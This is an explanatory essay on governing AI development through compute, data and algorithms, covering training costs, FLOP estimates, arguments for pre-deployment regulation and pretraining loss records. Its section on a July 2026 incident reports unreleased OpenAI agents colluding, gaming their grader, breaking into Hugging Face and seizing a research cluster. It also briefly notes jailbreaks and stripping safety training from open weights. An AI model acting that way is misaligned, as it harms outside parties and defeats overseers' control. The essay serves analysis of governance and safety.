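# Intervening While AI Is Being Trained: Government Control of Compute, Data and Algorithms

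## How AI systems are built, and from what

Governments can regulate an artificial intelligence (AI) system when people use it or earlier, while a company is building it. Rules for the building stage usually apply to something the builder needs, such as computer chips or training data. The United States, for instance, restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and some laws impose duties on developers once training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. Understanding these rules requires a rough idea of how developers build AI systems and what they build them from.

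Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The biggest networks have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A training program sets them automatically, adjusting them slightly and repeatedly until the function does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Engineers call the resulting function a model and the trained values of its parameters the model's weights.

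### From design to deployment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) splits a model's life into development and deployment. Development is everything that happens before anyone puts the model to use: design, a first and very broad phase of training (pretraining), and further training that shapes the result (post-training). Meta, the owner of Facebook, described these steps in unusual detail for its model Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Newer models have long overtaken Llama, but the leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models.

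At the design stage, engineers choose the structure of the network, the data, and the model size that best fits their computation budget. To choose the size, Meta trained a series of small models, each using at most about a four-thousandth of the final budget, then fitted a curve to the results and extrapolated. This works because prediction error falls fairly regularly as computation grows. The result was a predicted best size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. (A token is a word or a piece of one, about four characters of English on average.) Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters and trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

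In pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the actual next token and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Meta ran this procedure on batches of up to 16 million tokens, using up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the standard hardware for the job. A pretrained model has absorbed the structure of language and a great deal of information about the world, but it is awkward to use. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, since that is a plausible way for the text to continue.

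Post-training turns this raw model into one people can use. Meta first trained Llama on examples of good answers, then on pairs of answers that people had ranked, which made it more likely to give the kind they preferred. At this stage Meta also trained the model to use software tools and did most of the safety training. Many developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising it for undesirable ones. In mathematics or programming, the reward can be automatic. A program checks the model's answer to a problem, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely.

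Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that post-training typically needs much less computing power, or compute, than pretraining, and this is still true for many models. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured every stage of training for Olmo 3, a family of models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, took about 1.05 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). After a round of fine-tuning shared by both versions, the ordinary chat version needed only about 7,000 more GPU-hours, while the reasoning version, which writes out long working before it answers, needed about 97,000. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, because the model had to produce a huge number of attempts, averaging more than 10,000 tokens each. The chips that updated the weights were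 idle about three quarters of the time, waiting for these attempts.

Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, used more compute to post-train its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model, according to *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Cursor gives no totals, and a specialised coding model may not be typical. Still, it is no longer safe to assume that post-training uses a negligible share of compute.

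All of these figures except Cursor's cover the final runs, the ones that produced a released model, and final runs use a minority of the compute that goes into development. Of the 8.34 million GPU-hours that went into Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues attribute 82% to experiments, failed runs and tests of alternative recipes. Reinforcement learning makes up 17% of the total once its own experiments are included. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern in financial data. Final runs took about 10% of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2024, and about 12% and 23% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax in roughly the following year. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations performed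 than of spending.

Deployment begins when anyone, including the developer's own staff, starts using the finished model. Running a trained model to produce outputs is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but models produce so many answers that Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that inference took up most of the world's AI compute. The balance can differ at a leading developer. Working from press reports, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent roughly $9.7 billion in total in 2025, of which about $4.1 billion went to training.

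### Counting training compute

Training compute, the size of a training run, is usually measured as a total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. The two measures are easy to confuse because their abbreviations are nearly the same.

Researchers estimate training compute with a simple formula:

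$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the total training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The network uses roughly two to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, or four more.

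For Llama 3.1 405B, $N$ is 405 billion and $D$ is 15.6 trillion:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Meta gives the same total but may well have used the same formula, so its figure is weaker confirmation than an independent estimate would be. The chips' speed provides a separate check. Meta reports that each chip performed about 400 trillion operations per second in the main part of the run. At that rate, 16,384 chips would need about 67 days of uninterrupted work to reach $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a realistic length for a run this large.

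The formula also works for older models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists $3.14 \times 10^{23}$. Llama therefore took about 120 times as much compute as GPT-3. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or about 13 times as much as Llama. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

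Inference skips the adjustment step, so it takes about two operations per parameter per token. Llama would have to process some 47 trillion tokens during inference, three times as many as in its training data, to use as much compute as pretraining did.

The estimate needs care with mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, so $N$ has to be the number in use, as it is in the table of open models in *ÜberWeb* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its training compute more than thirtyfold. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the standard formula for pretraining, but for reinforcement learning it adds up the compute used to generate the attempts, score them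 against a reference copy of the model and update the weights. Two people working in good faith can therefore reach different totals for the same model if only one of them counts post-training.

### Compute, data, algorithms and people

Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Physically, it consists of chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the AI compute then running worldwide. OpenAI rents most of this from cloud companies such as Microsoft, so the firm that trains a model often does not own the chips it uses.

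A model learns from data. About half of Llama's pretraining tokens dealt with general knowledge, a quarter dealt with mathematics and reasoning, 17% were code, and 8% were multilingual text. Much of the material came from the web. Meta removed duplicates and filtered out sites likely to contain unsafe content or large amounts of personal information. Choices like these are part of a model's design and affect what it knows.

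Algorithms are the structure of the network and the procedures for training it. The best-known example is the Transformer, a network structure that Google researchers published in 2017. It made much better use of compute and data than earlier designs. Llama uses a standard version of the Transformer, which Meta's engineers chose over a mixture-of-experts design to keep training stable. Meta credits Llama's gains over its predecessors mainly to better data and a larger training run.

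Skilled people are the fourth input, and they matter to the other three. Sastry and colleagues point out that the Transformer's inventors worked with about as much data and compute as researchers already had, so the advance came from their ideas. People also write the example answers and rank the outputs that post-training depends on, and they carry knowledge of what works. Denain and Wu note that a company that learns from the leaders' results should in theory be able to skip much of the experimentation that takes up most of a leader's research compute. The three companies they studied are too few to show whether this happens in practice.

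### Weights, and why nobody can recall a released copy

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. Stored at two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Running the full model requires more than ten H100 chips to hold it in memory, but anyone with access to the file can copy it by downloading it. Whoever has the weights can then use the model without the chips and data that went into making it.

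Many developers keep the weights on servers they control. Users send questions and receive answers, and the developer can change the model, shut it down or refuse a customer. Meta instead published Llama's weights, both pretrained and post-trained, which makes Llama an open-weight model. Each download is a complete copy that runs without any contact with Meta. If Meta took down the download page, existing copies would still work and their holders could pass them on. Meta's licence sets conditions on use, but these are enforced through the courts and don't technically restrict what a holder can do with the file.

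People who hold the weights can also train the model further, usually for a small fraction of the original cost. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 by training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further on a large body of code. Someone else could use further training to remove a model's safety training.

### What a government can do with an input

Sastry and colleagues distinguish three capacities that governments can gain by acting on compute, and the terms also apply to the other inputs. *Visibility* means knowing who has the input and how they use it. A government might require cloud companies to report customers who run very large training jobs, or keep a register of advanced chips and their owners. *Allocation* means influencing who gets the input. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives academic researchers computing time that they could not afford at market prices.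 A state can also keep chips from a rival country to try to slow it down.

*Enforcement* means responding when somebody breaks a rule, and the usual response involving an input is to withhold it. If the law required certain safety measures during training and a developer ignored them, the government could order cloud companies to stop serving that developer. The chips would then go to other customers, so the order would also change the allocation of compute. Sastry and colleagues accept that their categories overlap in this way. Enforcement differs from allocation in the reason for denying access. A chip export ban applies to buyers in a country whether or not they have done anything wrong, whereas the cut-off developer has broken a specific rule and could presumably regain access by complying.

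## The argument for regulating AI before it is deployed

Most product law deals with the finished article. Governments bar the sale of goods that fail a standard, restrict harmful uses, and make manufacturers pay for the damage their products cause. Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for advanced AI to include rules of this kind. But they argue that such rules cannot protect against the most severe risks unless governments also regulate development. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

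1. One copy of a trained model runs on relatively little hardware, so a regulator cannot reliably find every computer running it.
2. Weights can reach people who ignore the law. A developer may publish them, or a hacker or insider may steal them for a criminal group or a hostile state.
3. Some models could do damage out of all proportion to the job someone gave them. A regulator who watched only very large deployments, or sensitive ones such as power grids, would miss these.
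4. Such damage can start inside the company that built the model, before any customer has access.
5. Some of it would be too large for anyone to pay for afterwards, or impossible to undo.
6. So rules that apply only at deployment leave the most severe risks uncovered, and governments need rules for development too.
7. Developers cannot build the most capable models without large amounts of certain inputs, and a state can watch and withhold at least one of them, compute.
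8. So inputs, and compute above all, are a practical place to apply the rules.

The point about damage that nobody could pay for comes from a different part of the paper, on when governments should act in advance. The argument depends on this point because fines and lawsuits after the event might otherwise be enough.

Hidden copies of a model are mainly a problem once its weights have left the developer. Serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips in large data centres, which are fairly easy to find, but a thief may need only a few dozen chips to run one copy. Sastry and colleagues illustrate disproportionate damage with a model that helps someone design a new pathogen. The model might run once, on an ordinary computer, and the design could then circulate without it. They also worry about future models that could spread through computer networks by themselves.

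Much of this reasoning comes from an earlier white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which describes three problems. The two papers share six authors, and several authors on each worked at OpenAI, so their agreement is not independent support.

Their *unexpected capabilities problem* is that developers may not know what a model can do. Prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but a particular skill can improve abruptly. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and users keep finding new abilities after release. For instance, they discovered that telling a model to reason step by step made it better at solving problems.

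The *deployment safety problem* is that safeguards on a released model can fail. Determined users find prompts that get around them, and the developer often cannot tell whether a request is harmful, because a propagandist and an office manager may ask for nearly the same text.

The *proliferation problem* is that abilities spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Google DeepMind had a model that outperformed it. Anderljung and colleagues warn that their examples may not be typical. They also point out that thieves can steal a model before its release, and a rule that applies at release then comes too late.

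The unexpected capabilities problem also affects regulators who step in during training, because they won't know about any abilities that are discovered only after wide use. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want rules at every stage, including after release. Most of their proposed initial safety standards concern testing a finished model and deciding how to release it. They describe risk assessment before training as a nascent practice that needs more work. Their paper makes a good case for acting before release but a weaker one for acting before training.

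### Harm before release: the July 2026 incident

In 2024, the claim that a model could do serious harm while still inside the company that developed it was largely speculative. It can now be tested against a real incident, which happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

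OpenAI was running several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well AI can break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents (copies of a model that carry out a task by taking actions on a computer), each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents' tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents had already found a way to produce the required answers, but they reasoned, wrongly, that the scoring program would check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it.

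According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a research model the company never meant to release, running with weaker safeguards than its public products. The agents took credentials and some private data from Hugging Face, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

OpenAI did not know about the attack for about a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruders had reached its data. It traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, then quarantined the model's weights and delayed its largest reinforcement learning runs.

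This strongly supports the claim about harm before release. An unreleased model damaged an outside company, and a law that took effect only when a developer sold or released a model would not have applied. The misbehaviour also began earlier than the internal use that Sastry and colleagues had in mind. OpenAI says the first unauthorised message was sent during a training run on May 12. It also says one of its teams noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but its significance was not conveyed to the people who later handled the incident. These details come from OpenAI alone, since METR did not investigate the training runs. The incident does not appear to be isolated. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other cases of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

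It does much less to support the case for controlling inputs. It was already public knowledge that OpenAI was training very large models, so a regulator would have learned nothing new from a register of chips. OpenAI failed to isolate its agents, monitor them properly and act on an early warning. Rules on how companies contain and monitor models during testing would address those failures directly, while a compute threshold could at most determine which companies have to follow the rules.

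The incident also did not cause damage that nobody could compensate for. OpenAI reasonably calls it a "warning shot", but it is still an inference that a serious break-in could lead to a catastrophe.

### Why compute is the proposed handle

A government could regulate AI development without controlling compute, data or algorithms, by ordering developers to test their models and guard the weights. But it would still need to know who the developers are and have a way to stop any that disobeyed, and controlling one of those inputs could provide both.

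Sastry and colleagues used their own judgement to rate the inputs and the trained model on four properties. Detectability is how easily an outsider can tell that somebody has an input or model. Excludability is how easily its holder or the state can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how well people can measure it. Supply concentration is high when only a few organisations can provide it.

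| | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is well suited to regulation mostly because it is physical. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and most large data centres are visible in satellite images. The owner can cut off a user by disconnecting the chips, and two customers can't use the same computing power at the same time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

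The supply chain is also unusually concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

Data and algorithms consist of information. Their owners can keep them secret, but once somebody publishes a dataset or a method, anyone can easily copy it, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it failed to restrict an encryption algorithm. People are hard to measure, and rights to privacy and free association limit how far a state may control them.

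Few organisations can produce a trained model, but a stolen copy is as hard to trace as any other file. A state therefore has much more control before the weights exist than after they have leaked.

The high scores for compute need some qualification, because finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its customers are doing, and most data centres also handle work unrelated to AI. To learn more, a government would have to make the owners monitor their customers and report on them.

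A bigger weakness is that compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is what governments care about. Every year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will probably still need enormous amounts of compute, so a few large developers will reach new abilities first. On this view, controlling compute mostly delays the point at which an ability becomes widely available, and society has to use that time to prepare.

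Rules aimed at giant clusters don't help with specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, less than a five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. If an equally small model turned out to be useful for designing pathogens, those rules would miss it.

### Objections and replies

#### Early control means acting in ignorance

In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) described a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. A government that intervenes during training acts when it knows least about the technology's effects. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on global AI governance, notes that some early attempts to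 regulate cyberspace went too far.

One reply is that waiting can make intervention useless. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of border closures in a pandemic, which work best before the disease has spread, when the least is known about it. The analogy is only partly convincing, because officials who close a border usually know that the disease is harmful, while people disagree about whether a model still in training is dangerous.

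A better reply is that regulators can learn from existing models, since a government can study the current generation while companies prepare the next. How much this helps depends on how abruptly models' abilities change between generations.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting and recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct later. By that standard, publishing the weights of a possibly dangerous model is a very bad decision, because nobody can take it back. A duty to report large training runs meets the standard well, since a legislature can repeal it. A permanent ban on some kind of training is harder to judge, because governments could lift it but would have trouble finding out what had been lost because of it.

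#### It burdens people who have harmed no one

Input controls apply to every large user of compute, most of whom will never cause a disaster. Sastry and colleagues point out that the law already imposes such broad controls where misuse could be terrible. The Chemical Weapons Convention regulates certain chemicals and their precursors, and legitimate manufacturers have to follow these rules because someone else might use the chemicals to make a weapon. States restrict access to nuclear material for similar reasons.

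The precursor comparison shows that such burdens can be acceptable, but the risks from chips are harder to predict. Regulators list a chemical because chemists know which weapon it can help to make. The same cluster of chips could produce a translation system or a dangerous model, and its owner may not know in advance how dangerous the result will be.

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which is the closer analogy. Enriching uranium and training a large model both require expensive facilities and a scarce physical input whose quality inspectors can measure. The chip industry is in some ways easier to supervise, because some steps in chip production have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59. Sastry and colleagues give nuclear controls some credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons, but acknowledge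 that North Korea still acquired them.

They also acknowledge where the nuclear analogy fails. Border guards can detect uranium because it is radioactive, but they have no comparable way to detect a chip. Enriched uranium also has far fewer uses than a capable model. Most importantly, someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain the material, while someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and no longer needs the training cluster. Guarding only the chips would therefore leave the weights open to theft, a gap with no real equivalent in nuclear controls.

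Another difficulty is that international controls can take years to negotiate. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) counts seven years from the first American proposals for international control of nuclear material in 1946 to the speech that started serious talks. Negotiating the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency took three more years, and the statute came into force a year after that.

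To keep the burden small, Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and chips not designed for AI. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022. Renting enough compute for a training run of $10^{26}$ FLOP cost at least $100 million when they wrote, far more than any university laboratory could afford. They would also limit compute controls to risks too large to compensate for afterwards.

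As computation gets cheaper, a fixed limit covers more and more developers, so the exemption for small users will shrink unless governments update the limit. In early 2024 no known training run had reached $10^{26}$ FLOP, and Grok 4 has since used about five times that much. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such limits at least once a year. But a government that raises the limit to spare smaller firms also exempts models as capable as the ones that originally worried it.

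#### It threatens privacy and concentrates power

Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) advocate compute governance in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, but call it a "double-edged sword" that authoritarian governments could use to entrench themselves. Reports on who is using compute, and for what, could expose trade secrets or personal information, and a central store of such reports would attract spies. If chips came with a remote off switch, a hacker might learn to use it. Large companies might capture the regulator and turn the rules against smaller competitors.

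Bernabei and colleagues ask who would do the checking and why anyone should trust them. They recall that in 2016 the FBI demanded Apple's help in unlocking a suspected terrorist's iPhone. Apple fought the demand, and the FBI paid someone else to break in before a court had ruled, so the legal limits of such demands remained unclear. Companies might resist inspections of their chips for the same reasons.

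Technical measures can solve part of the privacy problem. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already know how many chips a customer uses, of what type and for how long. The companies could report this for very large customers without looking at anyone's data. Researchers also hope that chips will be able to confirm that a training run followed the rules without revealing anything else, but nobody has yet shown that this would be secure.

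The danger of concentrated power is harder to remove through technical design. Sastry and colleagues propose legal limits on what regulators may demand, along with court review, whistleblower protections and public reports. These safeguards are sensible but probably weakest in the countries where people would need them most.

Even supporters of very strong controls concede that these could lead to lasting authoritarian rule. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call on governments to build the capacity to halt advanced AI development worldwide. They rate the risks of war, misuse and loss of control as "Low" under their plan, but rate the risk of something like a permanent authoritarian regime as "Mid", the same rating they give it if governments continue with light regulation.

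#### Other industries manage with rules on products

For most uses of AI, this objection seems right. If a bank's model refuses loans unfairly or a hospital's model misreads scans, a regulator can investigate the harm and identify the organisation responsible. *Architecture Without an Architect?* similarly argues that AI mostly changes activities that authorities already oversee, so regulation does not need a complete overhaul. Sastry and colleagues might agree, since they reserve their argument for the most severe risks.

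Regulating AI as a finished product breaks down when a model leaks, because the model can be copied. A car maker can recall a faulty car, and the car's owner cannot make a thousand more overnight, but a developer cannot recall a leaked model. Even so, rules on the finished product could cover much of the danger if developers could reliably remove a harmful ability from a model after training, and if that ability stayed removed when someone else obtained the weights. Researchers have found this hard to do.

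## How much of a model's ability pretraining settles

The case for regulating AI during training rests on the assumption that training largely determines what a model can do. Pretraining would be the obvious stage to target, since it comes first and usually takes most of the compute in a final run. Until recently, outsiders had little direct evidence of how much pretraining contributed to the abilities of the leading companies' models. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published a record of how well its pretrained models predict text, and Anthropic published its own on December 4. Comparing these records with the same models' test scores suggests that pretraining sets a minimum level of ability and that later training can add a great deal to it.

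### What pretraining loss measures

Both companies published their models' pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation using the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, the evaluator takes the natural logarithm of the probability the model predicted for it and reverses the sign. The loss is the average of these numbers over the text.

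Suppose each word is one token, and the model gives "really" a probability of 50%, "like" 25% and "chocolate" 10%. The loss is then

$$\frac{-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.25 - \ln 0.1}{3} \approx \frac{0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30}{3} \approx 1.46$$

If a better model gave "chocolate" 20%, the loss would fall to about 1.23. A loss of zero would mean that the model had predicted every token correctly with complete certainty. No model can do that on real text, because the same words can be followed by "chocolate" in one sentence and "cheese" in another.

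A loss $L$ also converts back into a typical probability, $e^{-L}$. Here 1.46 corresponds to about 23%, and 1.23 to about 29%.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks this number captures something fundamental. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, because a program that assigns the right token a high probability can store it in a short code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that modern AI's many techniques mostly harness intelligence that comes from training one large compressor. If so, pretraining should settle most of a model's ability.

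### What the scaling law predicts

The regular fall in prediction error that let Meta plan Llama from small runs is called a scaling law. A common way to write it is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{k}{C}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is training compute and $L_\infty$ is a floor that no amount of compute can get below. Engineers estimate the floor and the constants $k$ and $\alpha$ from smaller runs.

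The exponent $\alpha$ is small, so even a modest improvement takes much more compute. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the floor is 0.5, the current loss is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Ten times the compute shrinks the gap above the floor by about a fifth, from 0.40 to 0.32, so the loss falls to 0.82. Another tenfold increase brings it to 0.75. The first increase lowers the loss by 0.08, and the second, which takes ten times as much additional compute, lowers it by less than 0.07.

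The law implies that if compute grows by the same multiple every year and nothing else changes, the loss should fall a little more slowly each year. Better algorithms and data also lower the loss, and researchers often count them as extra "effective compute". A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

The law doesn't predict which skills appear at which loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, pointing out in response to OpenAI's record that nobody had predicted this.

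### The two companies' records

OpenAI tested 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022, on a fixed sample of its own private code. This is a good test because the models cannot have memorised the code from the web. In remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5*, members of the GPT-4.5 team called it their best test of this kind and joked that a model is its loss on the company's code. However, the sample is small and gives little direct evidence of how well a model predicts ordinary prose.

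According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It then barely moved for almost three years. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, was little better than GPT-4 by this measure. The larger GPT-4.5 did better, at about 0.876. In 2026 the loss dropped sharply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, compared with about 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

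METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two connected straight lines to the pretraining loss of the released models. The fit shows loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The multiple is uncertain because the steeper line covers less than a year. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

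Anthropic's record starts in March 2023 with Claude 1, which had a loss of 0.313. The loss was 0.279 for three versions of Claude Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. An unreleased model from November 2026 reached 0.225. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own test data and units. Anthropic's lower numbers therefore do not mean that its models predict text better.

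### Why OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026

Under the scaling law, the speed at which loss falls depends on how fast effective compute grows:

$$-\frac{dL}{dt} = \alpha\, g\, (L - L_\infty)$$

Here $g$ is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth multiple. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, $g$ has to be at least seven times as large, which means raising the old yearly multiple to the seventh power. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining had been growing fivefold a year, it would have to grow about 78,000-fold a year, which is implausible. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, about 17-fold yearly growth would be enough, which is still very fast, but a company making up for lost time might manage it for a while. So whether such a speedup is plausible depends largely on why the earlier progress was so slow.

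One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated improvements, and chips it had not yet used for a successful large run, in quick succession. The timing fits, since about five or six months separate that model from GPT-6.2 Astra and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw thinks this is the leading explanation but doesn't claim it is certain.

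Another possibility is that researchers really are finding better methods faster, perhaps because AI now does some of the research. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki apparently thinks AI could conceivably bring a rush of fundamental advances to pretraining as early as 2027, similar to the one it has already brought to mathematics.

Anthropic's record provides a partial test. If the whole field had begun to find better methods several times as fast, Anthropic's loss should also have started falling much faster. The pace only roughly doubled, from about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 and Mythos Preview to about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the unreleased November model. This comparison uses only a few points and could miss an acceleration that began shortly before April, but it fits the catch-up explanation better than a sevenfold acceleration across the field.

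Measurement may account for some of the rest. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models split text into tokens. If a new method splits the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the average loss per token rises by about 11%, even though the model is no worse. Without a correction, such a change would hide progress before 2026 and make the later acceleration look too large. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it. OpenAI might also have put more code into its training data, which would lower its loss on code more than on other text.

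Several of these causes probably contributed. If OpenAI was mainly catching up, its loss should start to fall more slowly once it has used up the backlog. The improvement from GPT-6.2 Astra to the unreleased model shows that this slowdown hadn't clearly begun by November, but one more model is very little evidence.

### Similar loss, very different ability

A widely repeated example suggests that models with about the same loss can differ in ability, so pretraining doesn't settle everything. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 reportedly had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general test of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives these only as capability scores, while others attribute them to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

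The comparison comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, took the losses from OpenAI's record, but the scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the index. Epoch AI publishes slightly different scores of its own:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's internal index | Epoch AI's published index |
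|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |

On Epoch AI's index, the difference between GPT-4o and o3 is 18 points instead of 22. That is still large, and the two models' uncertainty ranges are far apart. The change in tokens can't explain the difference either, because that change came before both models.

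OpenAI pretrained GPT-4.5 much better than GPT-4o but didn't train it to reason at length, and it scored about 9 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Better pretraining therefore helped, but the reinforcement learning that produced o3 helped about twice as much, with almost no change in loss. These figures only roughly separate the two effects, since OpenAI presumably improved other parts of post-training as well.

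The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because it has disclosed which pretrained model it used. It built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as its chat model V3, mainly through reinforcement learning. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133 and R1, released less than a month later, at 140. Anthropic's three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 likewise rose from 130 to 133 and then 140 on its internal index.

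Loss can also improve without a matching rise in measured ability. Radar Digital reports that, according to METR, capability scores accelerated much less in 2026 than OpenAI's loss did, and researchers disagree about why. An index built from benchmarks may miss some kinds of improvement, or the last few hundredths of loss may matter less than they appear to.

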